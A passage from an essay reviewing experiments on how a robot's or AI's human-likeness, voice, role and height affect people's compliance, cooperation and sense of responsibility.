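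The combination of the two also mattered. Students felt most responsible, averaging 5.2, when the robot was both machine-like and a subordinate. Hinds and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to see such a robot as a tool, like a hammer, which cannot take responsibility for anything.

More recent experiments suggest that a human-like manner can reduce an AI's influence. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more human-like they thought the AI was, the less often they changed their answer. In the second, an AI voice advised participants on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant charges too little. They preferred the human-like voice but followed the robotic one more.

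Scott-Sharoni's explanation is automation bias, a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. This makes sense for trivia, where objectivity is useful, but it fits less well with the Chinese experiment on AI supervisors, where people followed the manager called Archie more closely than the one called Algorithm CyBer. However, Archie was recommending volunteer work at a children's home, and people may care less about objectivity when asked to do something kind.

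In the third experiment, a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less and less with the human-like AI, while their cooperation with the robotic one stayed steady. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate if the human-like AI failed to cooperate. If they did, they were treating it more like a person, since people also retaliate against each other. Lower cooperation or compliance therefore does not always mean that people are treating an AI as a machine. In the fourth experiment, a driving simulation, people did not consistently obey either AI.

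These experiments don't fully support the title of Georgia Tech's article, because they varied how human the AI seemed, not whether it was a friend. The two are separate, since a company could give a supervisor a warm human voice or a companion a flat robotic one. In Shanghai, the friend-like chatbot received more of the students' money, at least in the early rounds.

Other research on human-likeness has had mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites several experiments that found no significant effect of a robot's human-likeness on compliance, and one in which people complied more often with a robot security guard if they saw it as human-like. It also cites an experiment by Goetz and colleagues in which people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. A playful voice may suit a companion but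 undermine a supervisor, so using the same voice for both could put one of them at a disadvantage. To address this, researchers could test each role with both a playful and a serious voice.

Physical details unrelated to a machine's official role can also have large effects. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a short or a tall robot asked 44 people to volunteer for a long questionnaire. They answered an average of 133 questions for the short robot and 81 for the tall one. If researchers made their robot supervisor taller than their robot companion, they could easily mistake an effect of height for resistance to authority.
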